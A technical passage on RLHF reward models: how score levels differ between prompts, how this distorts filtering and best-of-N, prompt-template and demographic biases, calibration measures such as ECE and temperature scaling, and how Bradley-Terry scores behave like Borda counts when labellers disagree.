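
Models trained with the correct averages selected the highest-rated sets for every seed. Models trained without averages ranked slightly more pairs correctly within prompts, but the sets they selected were rated about 0.1 points lower. A developer who chose between the two by pairwise accuracy, which common reward-model benchmarks measure, would pick the worse filter.

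A second experiment used training pairs from HelpSteer2 and included a Bradley-Terry model. At the larger size, the model with correct averages selected a set rated 0.18 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's. Adding the averages accounted for 0.06 points of that advantage. The version without averages was 0.12 points ahead of the Bradley-Terry model, though neither had direct information about levels. That version learned the size of the rating gap in each pair, while the Bradley-Terry model learned only which response won, and their training settings also differed.

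The distinction matters less when choosing among finished reward models. Among nine scorers, picking the one with the best pooled selection on half of the prompts, instead of the one with the best pairwise accuracy, raised the average rating on the other half by 0.04 points. This gain disappeared when the researchers left out 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. These prompts can't affect pairwise accuracy because their responses have no correct order, but a filter still has to keep all four responses or none.

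Better selection should eventually produce better trained models, but evidence for this is missing. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on preference data filtered by raw scores and again on data filtered by centred scores. Only 30% of the examples in the two sets combined appeared in both, yet each trained model beat the starting model in just 50 to 51% of judged comparisons, and neither beat the other. The test was too weak to show that filtering makes no difference, because its two judge models gave the same verdict on at most 27% of the prompts when the order of the responses was swapped, and training had barely improved on the starting model.

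### Errors in the levels

On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in scores from the same six reward models, and the rest was between responses to the same prompt. For human ratings, the estimated share between prompts was about zero, so knowing which prompt a response answered did not help predict its rating. Some of the differences in the models' scores between prompts follow prompt length. Every released model in the test scored responses to the longer half of the single-turn prompts lower than responses to the rest, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference.

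Such shifts make fixed thresholds unreliable. For five of the six reward models, thresholds set on HelpSteer kept about half of the HelpSteer2 responses, more than intended. The kept responses were no worse on average, with mean ratings of 3.2 to 3.4, but 3.4 to 8.5% of them had ratings below 2, compared with at most 3.1% in the data used to set the thresholds. Only Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B kept close to the intended share, at 32 to 33%.

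Errors in the level can also get into the ranking within a prompt, where by the usual argument an offset should do no harm. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how. Suppose every request for a technical article in the training data comes with two technical articles, and every request for an advertisement with two advertisements. A network that reads prompt and response together can attach a high level to the request for an article, or to the look of an article, and the training loss is the same either way. The score then becomes

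$$r(x,y) = r'(x,y) + C(x,\bar y)$$

where $r'$ is the part that ranks the responses and $C$ is a bias that depends on the prompt and on the typical form $\bar y$ of its responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy may write a technical article in reply to a request for an advertisement. If the high level belongs to the look of an article, it now comes along, and the wrong format can outscore the right one.

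Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats to show this. One example prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary reward model scored a technical article higher than an advertisement, at −3.01 against −3.15. The gap is tiny, and a few examples don't establish how often such reversals happen, but even a small advantage can make reinforcement learning drift toward one format if it is consistent.

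Their repair adds a second output to the reward model, computed at the end of the prompt, before the network reads the response. Training pulls this output and the scores under that prompt toward each other, so the output estimates the prompt's level, and the developer subtracts this estimate from the score. With the repair, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. The subtraction can't have changed their order, because it takes the same amount from both. The extra training term is the likelier cause, because it discourages the model from attributing large differences in level to the response.

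Results for the repair on its own are mixed. Wang and colleagues used it to train Llama-2-7B. Compared with ordinary RLHF, accuracy on DROP, a reading comprehension test, rose from 29.5 to 31.6, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model also got worse at ranking ordinary chat responses, with accuracy falling from 89.7% to 74.0%. The best results came from a version that also corrects for response length, which scored 3.67 on MT-Bench. A length correction alone scored 3.12, so removing levels seems to help when combined with a length correction, but these results give little support for removing levels alone.

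Details in a prompt that should be irrelevant can also shift the scores. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters to the answer. They found that a Skywork reward model scores the same response higher when the prompt mentions a white person or a man. A filter that pools such prompts would keep more of the responses written for white or male users, even if the responses were identical.

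The size of the shift depends on the response. The advantage was larger for responses that the policy had written under the white or male version of the prompt, so the score gap between two given responses depends on who is asking. A shift that was the same for every response would not affect best-of-N or GRPO, but this one can, and training on these scores can teach a policy to answer the two groups differently.

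Demir and colleagues want the policy to earn equal rewards on two versions of a prompt that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Comparing the two average scores directly would confuse a difference in quality with a difference in offset. They therefore rewrite the responses to one version with fixed rules, for instance changing "he" to "she", and score them under the other version alongside the responses originally written for it. The offset cancels because both sets are scored under the same prompt. This method doesn't work for unrelated prompts, such as a request for a limerick and a tax question, because no fixed rule can turn a response to one into a response to the other.

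### Why the levels can be useful and wrong

The two bodies of evidence are compatible if a level is the sum of a real difference in quality and an error. Let the level of prompt $x$ be $q(x)+b(x)$, where $q$ is the average quality of its responses and $b$ is an error unrelated to $q$. Keeping the levels leaves an error with variance $\operatorname{Var}(b)$. Removing them eliminates $b$ but also discards $q$, so the resulting error has variance $\operatorname{Var}(q)$. By this measure, keeping the levels is better whenever $q$ varies more between prompts than $b$ does.

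HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in whether some prompts have better responses than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the responses to each HelpSteer prompt in two and compared the average human rating of one half with that of the other. The correlation was 0.38, so response quality did differ between prompts. The average score that a reward model gave to one half correlated with the human ratings of the other half at 0.22 to 0.31, which is not much lower. On HelpSteer2, both kinds of correlation were close to zero or slightly negative. The reward models still gave some HelpSteer2 prompts higher average scores than others, but there was no difference in quality between prompts for those scores to reflect, so a filter gains nothing from using them to compare prompts.

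In another test, they replaced every HelpSteer prompt with one fixed instruction and scored the responses again. Scores still clustered by original prompt, since answers to the same question resemble each other. But the correlation between the models' averages and the human averages dropped from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. This suggests that a prompt's average score carries information about quality mainly when the network can compare the responses with what the prompt asked for.

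Shrinking the levels in proportion to their error seems to do little to improve a filter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted separate weights for a prompt's level and for a response's distance from it. This changed the selected sets by between −0.01 and +0.02 points on new prompts. Distances within a prompt also contain errors, so there may be little reason to discount one more than the other.

The demographic shift is still a problem. Filtering a dataset by score levels can raise its average rating while putting one group's prompts at a disadvantage, and an average over all prompts won't reveal this. A developer has to test for the error directly, for example by swapping the demographic attribute.

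### Good levels with poor choices

A judge's scores can also track quality differences between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) splits a judge's agreement with quality labels into between-prompt and within-prompt parts. Only the within-prompt part helps to choose among responses to one prompt, but an overall correlation mixes the two.

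Suppose an easy question has two answers that deserve 9 and 8, and a hard question has two that deserve 2 and 1. A judge that scores the first pair 8 and 9 and the second pair 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0.96 with the true values, but it picks the worse answer to both questions. The correlation is high because the judge distinguishes the easy question from the hard one, which doesn't help in best-of-N.

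The two Claude judges in the Poolwise experiments show a milder form of this. Using ten sampled ratings per response, Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected a set from HelpSteer with an average rating of 3.23, within the range of the six reward models. But when two responses to the same prompt had different human ratings, it gave them equal scores 36% of the time. It ranked 75% of the remaining pairs correctly. Sampling more ratings might break some of the ties, but a user who looked only at the filtered set would not know about them.

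### Fixing levels with ratings

Regression on absolute ratings is the more direct way to set the overall level of scores, because its loss penalises a wrong average. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Zhilin Wang et al., 2024) compared regression and Bradley-Terry training on the same data and discussed filtering by absolute score. Some developers combine the two losses, as in Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. On HelpSteer2, 27% of the variation in that model's scores was between prompts, the lowest share among seventeen released scorers, though it is also much larger than most of them.

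Regression on ratings is limited by how consistently raters use the scale. A rater who gives a poem 3 and a proof 2 is implicitly comparing them, and different raters may hold poems to different standards. Single ratings are also noisy. On HelpSteer2, estimates of a single rater's reliability (where 1 means no noise) ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the method.

The near-zero variation between HelpSteer2 prompts may be partly a result of how the responses were rated. Ratings of the two responses to a prompt had a correlation of −0.08. HelpSteer2 raters judged the responses one after another, whereas HelpSteer's ratings were independent, so the HelpSteer2 raters may have scored each response partly by comparing it with the other. If so, the ratings work more like comparisons than absolute scores, and regression on them would teach a model that all prompts have about equally good answers.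 Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't confirm this, because the two datasets also differ in their raters and in the source of their responses.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

The alternative is to show labellers two prompts, each with one response, and ask which response is better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) recommend such comparisons in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that labellers would make fewer mistakes, which is a separate reason from linking score levels between prompts.

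In their argument, the true quality of responses to one prompt follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Take the simple case in which its variance is $s^2$ for every prompt, and the average quality of a prompt is itself Gaussian with variance $t^2$. The difference in quality between two random responses is then distributed as

$$\Delta_{\text{same prompt}} \sim \mathcal N(0,\,2s^2), \qquad \Delta_{\text{different prompts}} \sim \mathcal N(0,\,2s^2+2t^2)$$

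Differences between prompts add to differences between responses, so pairs from different prompts are further apart on average. Sun and colleagues assume that larger differences are easier to see, and that a labeller picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta|\Delta|)$, where $\beta$ measures the labeller's ability. With $\beta s = 1$, labellers get 67.5% of same-prompt pairs right. For pairs from different prompts, they get 72.5% right if prompts differ from each other as much as responses to one prompt do ($t=s$), and 77.8% if $t^2=3s^2$. Sun and colleagues prove that labellers also do better on pairs from different prompts under other symmetric distributions with a single peak, provided that each extra unit of difference helps the labeller less than the one before.

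The researchers tested the idea on prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Three base language models and a fine-tuned version of each wrote the responses. Existing "golden" reward models labelled them in place of human annotators, with simulated mistakes added. For each setting, the researchers trained small reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs, used them to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts, and had the golden model score the picks. Training on pairs from different prompts gave clearly better results than training on pairs from the same prompt.

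A follow-up experiment showed that the gain came from variety. The golden model ranked ten responses to each prompt. Training on same-prompt pairs made of the two middle responses often produced a reward model of little use, and switching to pairs from different prompts helped a lot. Switching made little difference when the same-prompt pairs were made of the best and worst responses. Random same-prompt pairs were about as close in quality as the middle pairs, so ordinary preference data may lack variety too. Collecting more varied responses to each prompt would be another way to fix this.

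These experiments barely test whether the reward model's levels are right. Best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, so offsets don't affect it, and a reward model with badly wrong levels could still do well. The golden models' levels may also be wrong. If their developers trained them on same-prompt comparisons, that training didn't determine their levels, and a label for a pair from two prompts partly reflects the golden model's offsets. The new reward model would learn those offsets as if they were differences in quality.

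People may also find responses to different prompts much harder to compare, whereas a reward model only has to subtract two numbers. It isn't clear what would make a limerick better than an explanation of tax law. One labeller may ask which does its own job better, another may ask which is more useful, and a third may choose by personal taste. In the Gaussian argument, this difficulty amounts to a lower $\beta$ for pairs from different prompts. With $t=s$, a fairly modest drop in $\beta$, to below 71% of its same-prompt value, would cancel the advantage of these pairs. With $t^2=3s^2$, $\beta$ would have to fall by half.

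This confusion can also be systematic. If labellers consistently favour one topic, the reward model learns an offset that reflects the topic's appeal, and more votes only reinforce it. Comparing similar prompts, such as two questions about tax, would probably reduce this bias, but the score levels of distant topics would then be connected only through long chains of comparisons.

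## Measuring whether score gaps match preference rates

A reward model's score gaps imply preference rates, regardless of how high or low the scores are. For example, a gap of 1 implies that people prefer the higher-scored response 73% of the time. Checking these rates requires only human choices that the model didn't train on.

### From gaps to a calibration error

For each pair, the tester subtracts the lower score from the higher one and puts the gap through the logistic function. The result is the predicted probability that the higher-scored response won the comparison. Pairs with similar predictions go into one bin, and the tester compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of pairs that the higher-scored response actually won. For 1,000 pairs, the results might look like this:

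| Bin | Pairs | Average prediction | Corresponding gap | Higher-scored response won | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 0.2 | 53% | 2 points |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 0.6 | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 1.1 | 68% | 7 points |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 1.7 | 76% | 9 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 2.9 | 88% | 7 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

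$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed rate}_m-\text{average prediction}_m\,\big|$$

In this example, it is 5.3 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots observed preference rates against predicted ones, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points all lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident and its score gaps are too large.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) made an early plot of this kind for chat assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. They plotted accuracy against the score gap and compared it with the logistic curve. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning that the higher-scored response won somewhat more often than the score gap predicted.

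The order of the responses matters in this test. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If the tester computes the probability that the first response wins, the observed win rate is 100% in every bin, and even a perfectly calibrated model looks badly calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, once as a win with probability $p$ and once as a loss with probability $1-p$. Computing the probability that the higher-scored response wins, as in the table, gives the same ECE if the number of equal-width bins is even.

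A perfectly calibrated model still has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because observed rates fluctuate. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100%, chance alone produces an ECE of about 3 points. ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end.

A low ECE doesn't make a reward model useful, either. A model that gave every response the same score would predict 50% for every pair. Counted in both orders, exactly half of the outcomes would be wins, so its ECE would be zero. The Brier score penalises such a model. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. For a set of pairs with the same prediction $p$ and an observed rate $f$, it equals

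$$(p-f)^2+f(1-f)$$

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the predicted probability is exactly right, and it shrinks as a model gets better at separating clear cases from close ones. The model with identical scores has a Brier score of 0.25. The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.220, and only 0.003 of that comes from miscalibration. The Brier score is therefore good for comparing how informative two models are, but a calibration error that is obvious in a reliability diagram may barely change it.

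### Correcting the gaps

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every gap by one number $T$, chosen to minimise the usual Bradley-Terry loss on held-out comparisons. With $T=1.5$, the predictions in the table become 53%, 60%, 68%, 76% and 88%, which match the observed rates. Like any uniform rescaling, this does not change best-of-N choices, and in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ by half. This kind of miscalibration is the least worrying because a developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error can already compensate for it. It matters more when someone converts the gap to a probability, for example to decide which pairs to send to a human.

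Platt scaling fits two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $\sigma(a\cdot\text{gap}+b)$. For comparisons, $b$ should normally be zero. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the gap and should turn a probability of 73% into 27%, which happens only if $b=0$. A nonzero $b$ would mean that one position wins more often when the scores are equal. Without $b$, Platt scaling is temperature scaling with $a=1/T$.

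Isotonic regression replaces the logistic curve with a step function that never decreases as the gap grows. Suppose the higher-scored response wins 60%, 75%, 71% and 90% of comparisons at gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with 100 pairs at each gap. The second and third rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and predicts 73% for both. This flexibility helps if the errors vary irregularly with the gap, but with little data the steps fit noise.

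A correction like this also can't generally serve as a reward. Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and 0, and the higher-scoring response wins 73% of held-out votes when the gap is 1, as predicted, but only 80% when the gap is 2. In log odds, the corrected gaps are 1 between neighbours and 1.4 between the first and the last. No three scores can have these differences, because the two gaps of 1 add up to 2. The corrected gaps predict individual pairs well, but they can't be used to train a policy on scores.

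### How a pooled test hides errors

All these methods compute the corrected probability from the gap alone, so two pairs with the same gap get the same corrected probability. That is a problem if the same gap corresponds to different preference rates on different prompts.

Suppose half of the pairs with a gap of 1 come from factual prompts, where labellers prefer the higher-scored response 90% of the time, and half come from matters of taste, where they prefer it 56% of the time. The pooled rate is 73%, as predicted. The ECE is zero and the best temperature is 1, yet the prediction is 17 points too low on factual prompts and 17 too high on matters of taste. To match these rates, the gap would have to be 2.2 on the factual prompts and 0.24 on the others, a ninefold difference in prompt scale.

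Isotonic regression does no better, because it must assign the same number to a gap of 1 in both groups. The Brier score is 0.197 with the pooled prediction and 0.168 with the right prediction for each group, but a tester who has only the first figure has no reason to think it too high. Reinforcement learning would carry the error into the policy. With $\beta=1$ and equally likely responses, the optimal policy would choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time on both kinds of prompt. It would favour that response less than labellers do on factual prompts and more than they do on matters of taste.

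The apparent calibration also depends on the mixture of prompts in the test set. If 80% of the prompts are factual, the pooled rate is 83% and the model looks underconfident, but if only 20% are factual, the rate is 63% and the same model looks overconfident. A change in ECE between two datasets may therefore come solely from a different mixture of prompts.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about weather. One kind of day gets a forecast of 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow, and another gets 40% sun, 30% rain and 30% snow. If both kinds are equally common, and it rains on 20% of the first and 40% of the second, then it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain, even though that forecast is wrong for each kind of day.

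The remedy is to require calibration within groups. For every group of prompts $G$ and every gap $g$,

$$P(\text{higher-scored response wins}\mid \text{gap}=g,\; x\in G)=\sigma(g)$$

The groups can be topics, languages, or sets of response pairs, such as those in which one response is much longer. A model that meets the condition for one grouping may not meet it for another. For example, it may be calibrated on factual prompts as a whole but overconfident on chemistry and underconfident on history.

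This takes more data than a pooled test. About 30 pairs per group at a gap of 1 would be enough to detect the 17-point errors above. Detecting an error of 5 points takes about 300 pairs in each bin of each group, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. With five bins and ten groups, that is 15,000 comparisons. One vote per pair is enough, because the test averages over the pairs in a bin. The tester should choose the groups in advance, because searching through enough groups will turn up some that look miscalibrated by chance.

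The strictest version treats each prompt as its own group. Labellers would have to compare many responses to every prompt or vote repeatedly on the same pairs. Ordinary preference data have only one or a few comparisons per prompt, which is too few to test this. Fitting a separate temperature for each group is a practical compromise, but it can only correct differences between the groups someone has defined.

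*InfAlign* (2024) reports that a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons was miscalibrated on most prompts, to different degrees. The experiment scored 100 responses from the reference policy to each of 10 prompts. The result does not contradict Bai and colleagues, who found good calibration on helpfulness data, because *InfAlign* defines calibration differently. Under its definition, a response's score is calibrated if it equals the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower, so the median response should score 0.5. Scores that predict every vote correctly will fail this test if they bunch around an average, as scores often do. The experiment shows that the distribution of scores differs between prompts, which would also happen if some prompts had more varied responses.

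### What the labels stand for

The meaning of an observed rate depends on how the responses were labeled. Gap calibration tests predictions of how people vote, but many benchmarks label one response as right, for instance because it has the correct answer to a mathematics problem. With no votes to predict, a prediction of 73% is a level of confidence that the reward model has picked the right response.

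A reward model can be calibrated to labellers' votes but not to correctness. Suppose labellers prefer a correct proof to a flawed one 80% of the time. A model that reproduces their votes gives such pairs a score gap of 1.4, which predicts 80%. If the correct proof always scores higher, the model's accuracy on a correctness benchmark is 100%, so it looks 20 points underconfident. If 80% of labellers instead prefer a fluent wrong answer, the same gap still matches their votes, but the higher-scored response is always wrong, so the model looks extremely overconfident.

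Which sense is correct depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a mathematics answer is right should test against correct answers, while one who wants to know how users will choose should test against votes. Repeated votes on the same pair can show whether people disagree about it or the model is merely unsure which response they will prefer. A single vote per pair can't show this, and repeated votes are essential when the population is divided.

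### Results for current reward models

Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones. They left out the "Ties" category, where several responses can be right. To turn four scores into four probabilities, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

$$P(y_i \text{ is best}\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}+e^{r(x,y_3)}+e^{r(x,y_4)}}$$

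Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The formula in the paper's appendix instead divides the raw scores by their sum, which would give 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%. Its results would also change if a prompt offset were added to the scores. The paper describes the usual exponential step elsewhere, so the appendix probably omits it by mistake, but anyone repeating the test should check this.

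Each prompt contributes four predictions, one for each response. Thies and colleagues pooled the predictions, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and computed the ECE. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, and ranking the models by ECE correlated strongly with the benchmark's leaderboard. The correlation was strongest for safety and for "Focus", which tests whether a reward model detects off-topic responses. It was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and Focus allow degrees of correctness, which confidence can track, while a single small error makes an answer wrong in mathematics or precise instruction following.

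Part of the correlation may be an artifact of the measure. If a reward model is nearly certain about every prompt, its ECE is half its error rate, or 10 points at 80% accuracy and 15 points at 70%. Among very confident models, the more accurate ones must therefore have lower ECE. If the four scores never differ by more than about 0.2, all the predictions fall between 20% and 30%. Exactly one response in four is right, so the pooled ECE is zero, however accurate the model is. Fitting a temperature to each model first would help separate poor scaling from errors that rescaling can't fix.

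Thies and colleagues prove that good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on a choice among four responses, or the reverse. Suppose, for example, that half the labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, so equal scores predict every pairwise preference rate correctly. Equal scores also give each response a one-in-three chance of being the favourite, even though no labeller ranks B first.

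Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) fitted a correction and report a much lower figure in *WILDREWARD*. They trained WildReward on about 186,000 responses from real conversations. A language model rated each user's satisfaction from their next message, and the reward model learned to predict four of the rating levels. Its score is the expected level, a number between 1 and 4, so a score gap is a difference in satisfaction rather than log odds.

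Applying the logistic function to the raw gaps would therefore give inaccurate preference rates. On the normal difficulty level of RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, about half the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and WildReward ranked 87% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy of 77 to 78% implies that it ranked roughly 67 to 70% of the remaining pairs correctly, whereas the logistic function predicts at most 55% for them.

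Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to WildReward's scores on half of the data and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. They don't say whether they fitted a separate correction for ArmoRM. If they didn't, the comparison mostly shows that ArmoRM's scores were on a different scale. WildReward's low ECE also depends on a correction fitted to the same benchmark, and the two fitted parameters might not work on other data.

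It also doesn't rule out the problem with pooling. The smaller of the two WildReward models ranked 66% of coding pairs correctly, 79% of chat pairs and 90% of pairs where the right response was a refusal. These differences are harmless if the score gaps are correspondingly smaller for code and larger for refusals. If the gaps are similar across categories, a single Platt curve must be wrong for most of them.

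*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 for each response. The chance that one response beats another is the probability that its rating is higher, calculated from the two distributions. If two responses each have an even chance of a 5 or a 6, each wins 25% of the time and they tie 50% of the time, so anyone testing pairs has to decide how to count the ties.

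The paper's calibration test doesn't show whether score gaps match preference rates, because it doesn't use pairs. It groups the ratings into bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9), then compares the predicted tiers with labels that GPT-4o and humans had verified. On RewardBench, the untrained base model, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an ECE of 26.72%. Training on about 130,000 comparisons reduced it to 10.62%, and adding bad, normal and good labels to the training data reduced it to 5.18%. That last improvement is unsurprising, since the model had trained on the kind of label that the test measures. Its accuracy at choosing the better response on RewardBench fell slightly at the same time, from 91.3% to 88.9%. Well-calibrated tiers can still help with setting a quality threshold.

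| Reward model | Correction fitted after training | What the probability refers to | Test data | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward | Platt scaling, on half of the benchmark | The ranking of a pair is right | Other half of RM-Bench Normal | 2.76% |
| ArmoRM | Not stated | The ranking of a pair is right | RM-Bench Normal | 8.81% |
| Ordinal model, comparisons only | None reported | A response is bad, normal or good | RewardBench | 10.62% |
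| Ordinal model with tier labels | None reported | A response is bad, normal or good | RewardBench | 5.18% |

The figures don't form a ranking, because they measure different things under different conditions. All of them pool every kind of prompt.

### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

A correction fitted on one dataset may fail on another, and so may calibration that came from training alone. *RewardUQ* tests this for pairwise predictions, using reward models trained on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from a language model, with four methods of estimating uncertainty. Model selection first set an ECE limit of 5 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, which has different prompts and designated right answers, the ECE of the models built on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 10 points.

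That is encouraging, but the error could have doubled and still be within the limit of 10. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities close to 50%, and they tended to be slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%. A low average error can therefore come mostly from pairs with small score gaps, while the few large gaps, which have the most influence in reinforcement learning, are less reliable.

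Process reward models estimate how likely a partly finished solution is to end in the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they consistently overestimated this chance. The overestimates were larger when weaker language models wrote the solutions, and on harder problems, such as those from the AIME mathematics competition. The paper attributes the larger overestimates for weaker models to the fact that a process reward model gives the same estimate whichever language model has to finish the solution, although a weaker one is more likely to fail.

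Further training brought the average error close to zero for several language models and datasets, while the alternative calibration methods did poorly on the unfamiliar AIME problems. The errors are in predicted probabilities of success, so their size doesn't tell us how large the errors in Bradley-Terry gaps would be. But the experiment shows that a correction can work on familiar problems and fail on harder ones.

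*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested ordinary reward models on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. Accuracy fell in both cases. Unfamiliar prompts had relatively little effect on calibration. Surprisingly, calibration was excellent on responses far from the training data, even better than on familiar ones, but poor on moderately unfamiliar responses, where the reward model was overconfident.

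A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the reward model's score gaps apparently shrank on very strange text, where it was less accurate but well calibrated. On slightly strange text, its rankings also got worse, but its gaps stayed too large. The study predates current reward models, so its pattern may not hold for them. It is still a reason to test on responses that differ only slightly from the training data, such as those from a newer version of the same policy, because a test on obviously foreign text could miss the overconfidence.

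## What a gap measures when labellers disagree

If 60 of 100 labellers prefer response A to response B, a well-fitted reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This gap is calibrated for the pair, but very different situations can produce the same vote.

Suppose first that A and B are two summaries. Everyone finds A slightly better, but the difference is so small that people often pick B. Next, suppose students ask a chatbot about applying to college. A gives tips on essays, and B explains a grant for low-income students. The 60% who don't qualify for the grant mildly prefer A, while the 40% who do badly need B. Finally, suppose the prompt asks how vaccines work. A is written for parents and B for nursing students, and each group strongly prefers its own version. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

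| Situation | How much more people value their preferred response | Average advantage of A | Chance that a labeller gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference, noisy choices | 0.4 for everyone | +0.4 | 52% |
| Mild majority, strong minority | 2 for the 60%, 6 for the 40% | −1.2 | Near 100% |
| Two audiences | 6 for both groups | +1.2 | Near 100% |

The choice between the summaries hardly matters. The grant answer does more good on average than the essay tips, even though fewer labellers prefer it. For the vaccine question, the best policy would find out who is asking. Reinforcement learning treats all three cases alike because the score gap is the same. If both responses are equally likely under the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes A 98% of the time.

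Thies and colleagues argue that systems serving people with different values need to distinguish consensus from disagreement. A calibrated gap does this to some extent, since it is larger when 95% of labellers prefer one response than when 60% do, but it can't show why people disagree. Ordinary preference data don't include repeat judgements or how much labellers care. Asking the same labellers twice would separate noise from lasting disagreement, and asking how much they care would reveal a minority with strong preferences.

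### One score for a divided population

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects labellers' choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It includes who the labeller is, which instructions they followed and random lapses of judgement. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. For $n$ responses, the Borda count of $y$ is its average vote share against the others:

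$$\text{BC}(y)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y'\neq y}P(y\succ y')$$

The theorem assumes that labellers compare all pairs equally often and that the network can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, when the loss is at its minimum, the total number of wins that the scores predict for a response equals the number it received. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so responses with more wins must have higher scores.

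Add a third answer to the college question, with advice on interviews. Each group ranks the three consistently.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Grant information | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Interview advice | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The grant information has the highest average value, but the essay tips have the highest score. The essay tips score 1.24 above the grant information, which predicts that 78% of labellers prefer them, but only 60% do. The interview advice scores below the grant information, even though 60% of labellers prefer the interview advice. This happens because the interview advice never beats the essay tips, while the grant information beats them 40% of the time. If labellers had never compared the essay tips with the interview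 advice, both would score 0.41 above the grant information, which would fall to last place even though labellers' preferences were the same.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can also rank another response above one that beats every other response head to head. In Xing's example of inattentive labellers, the best response wins both its head-to-head votes, but the middle response has the higher Borda count, 0.64 against 0.60. The comparison with elections is imperfect. The survey cites Dai and Fleisig, who observe that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write any response and changes as developers collect data.

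Noise alone doesn't necessarily cause these problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if individual judgements scatter around the average in the same way for every response, then under mild conditions the fitted scores rank responses by average value. Without such an assumption, no method can reliably recover that ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data, because the same votes can come from different averages. The summaries and the college answers have identical votes, but their averages rank the responses in opposite orders, so any method that uses only the votes must get one of them wrong.

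Borda count reduces each person's values to a ranking, so the grant information would have the same Borda count if low-income students valued it at 2.1 instead of 8. Ignoring how strongly people feel hurts students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport. Someone who wants one response to win can rank its strongest rival last, even if they think the rival is good.

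### How often labellers disagree

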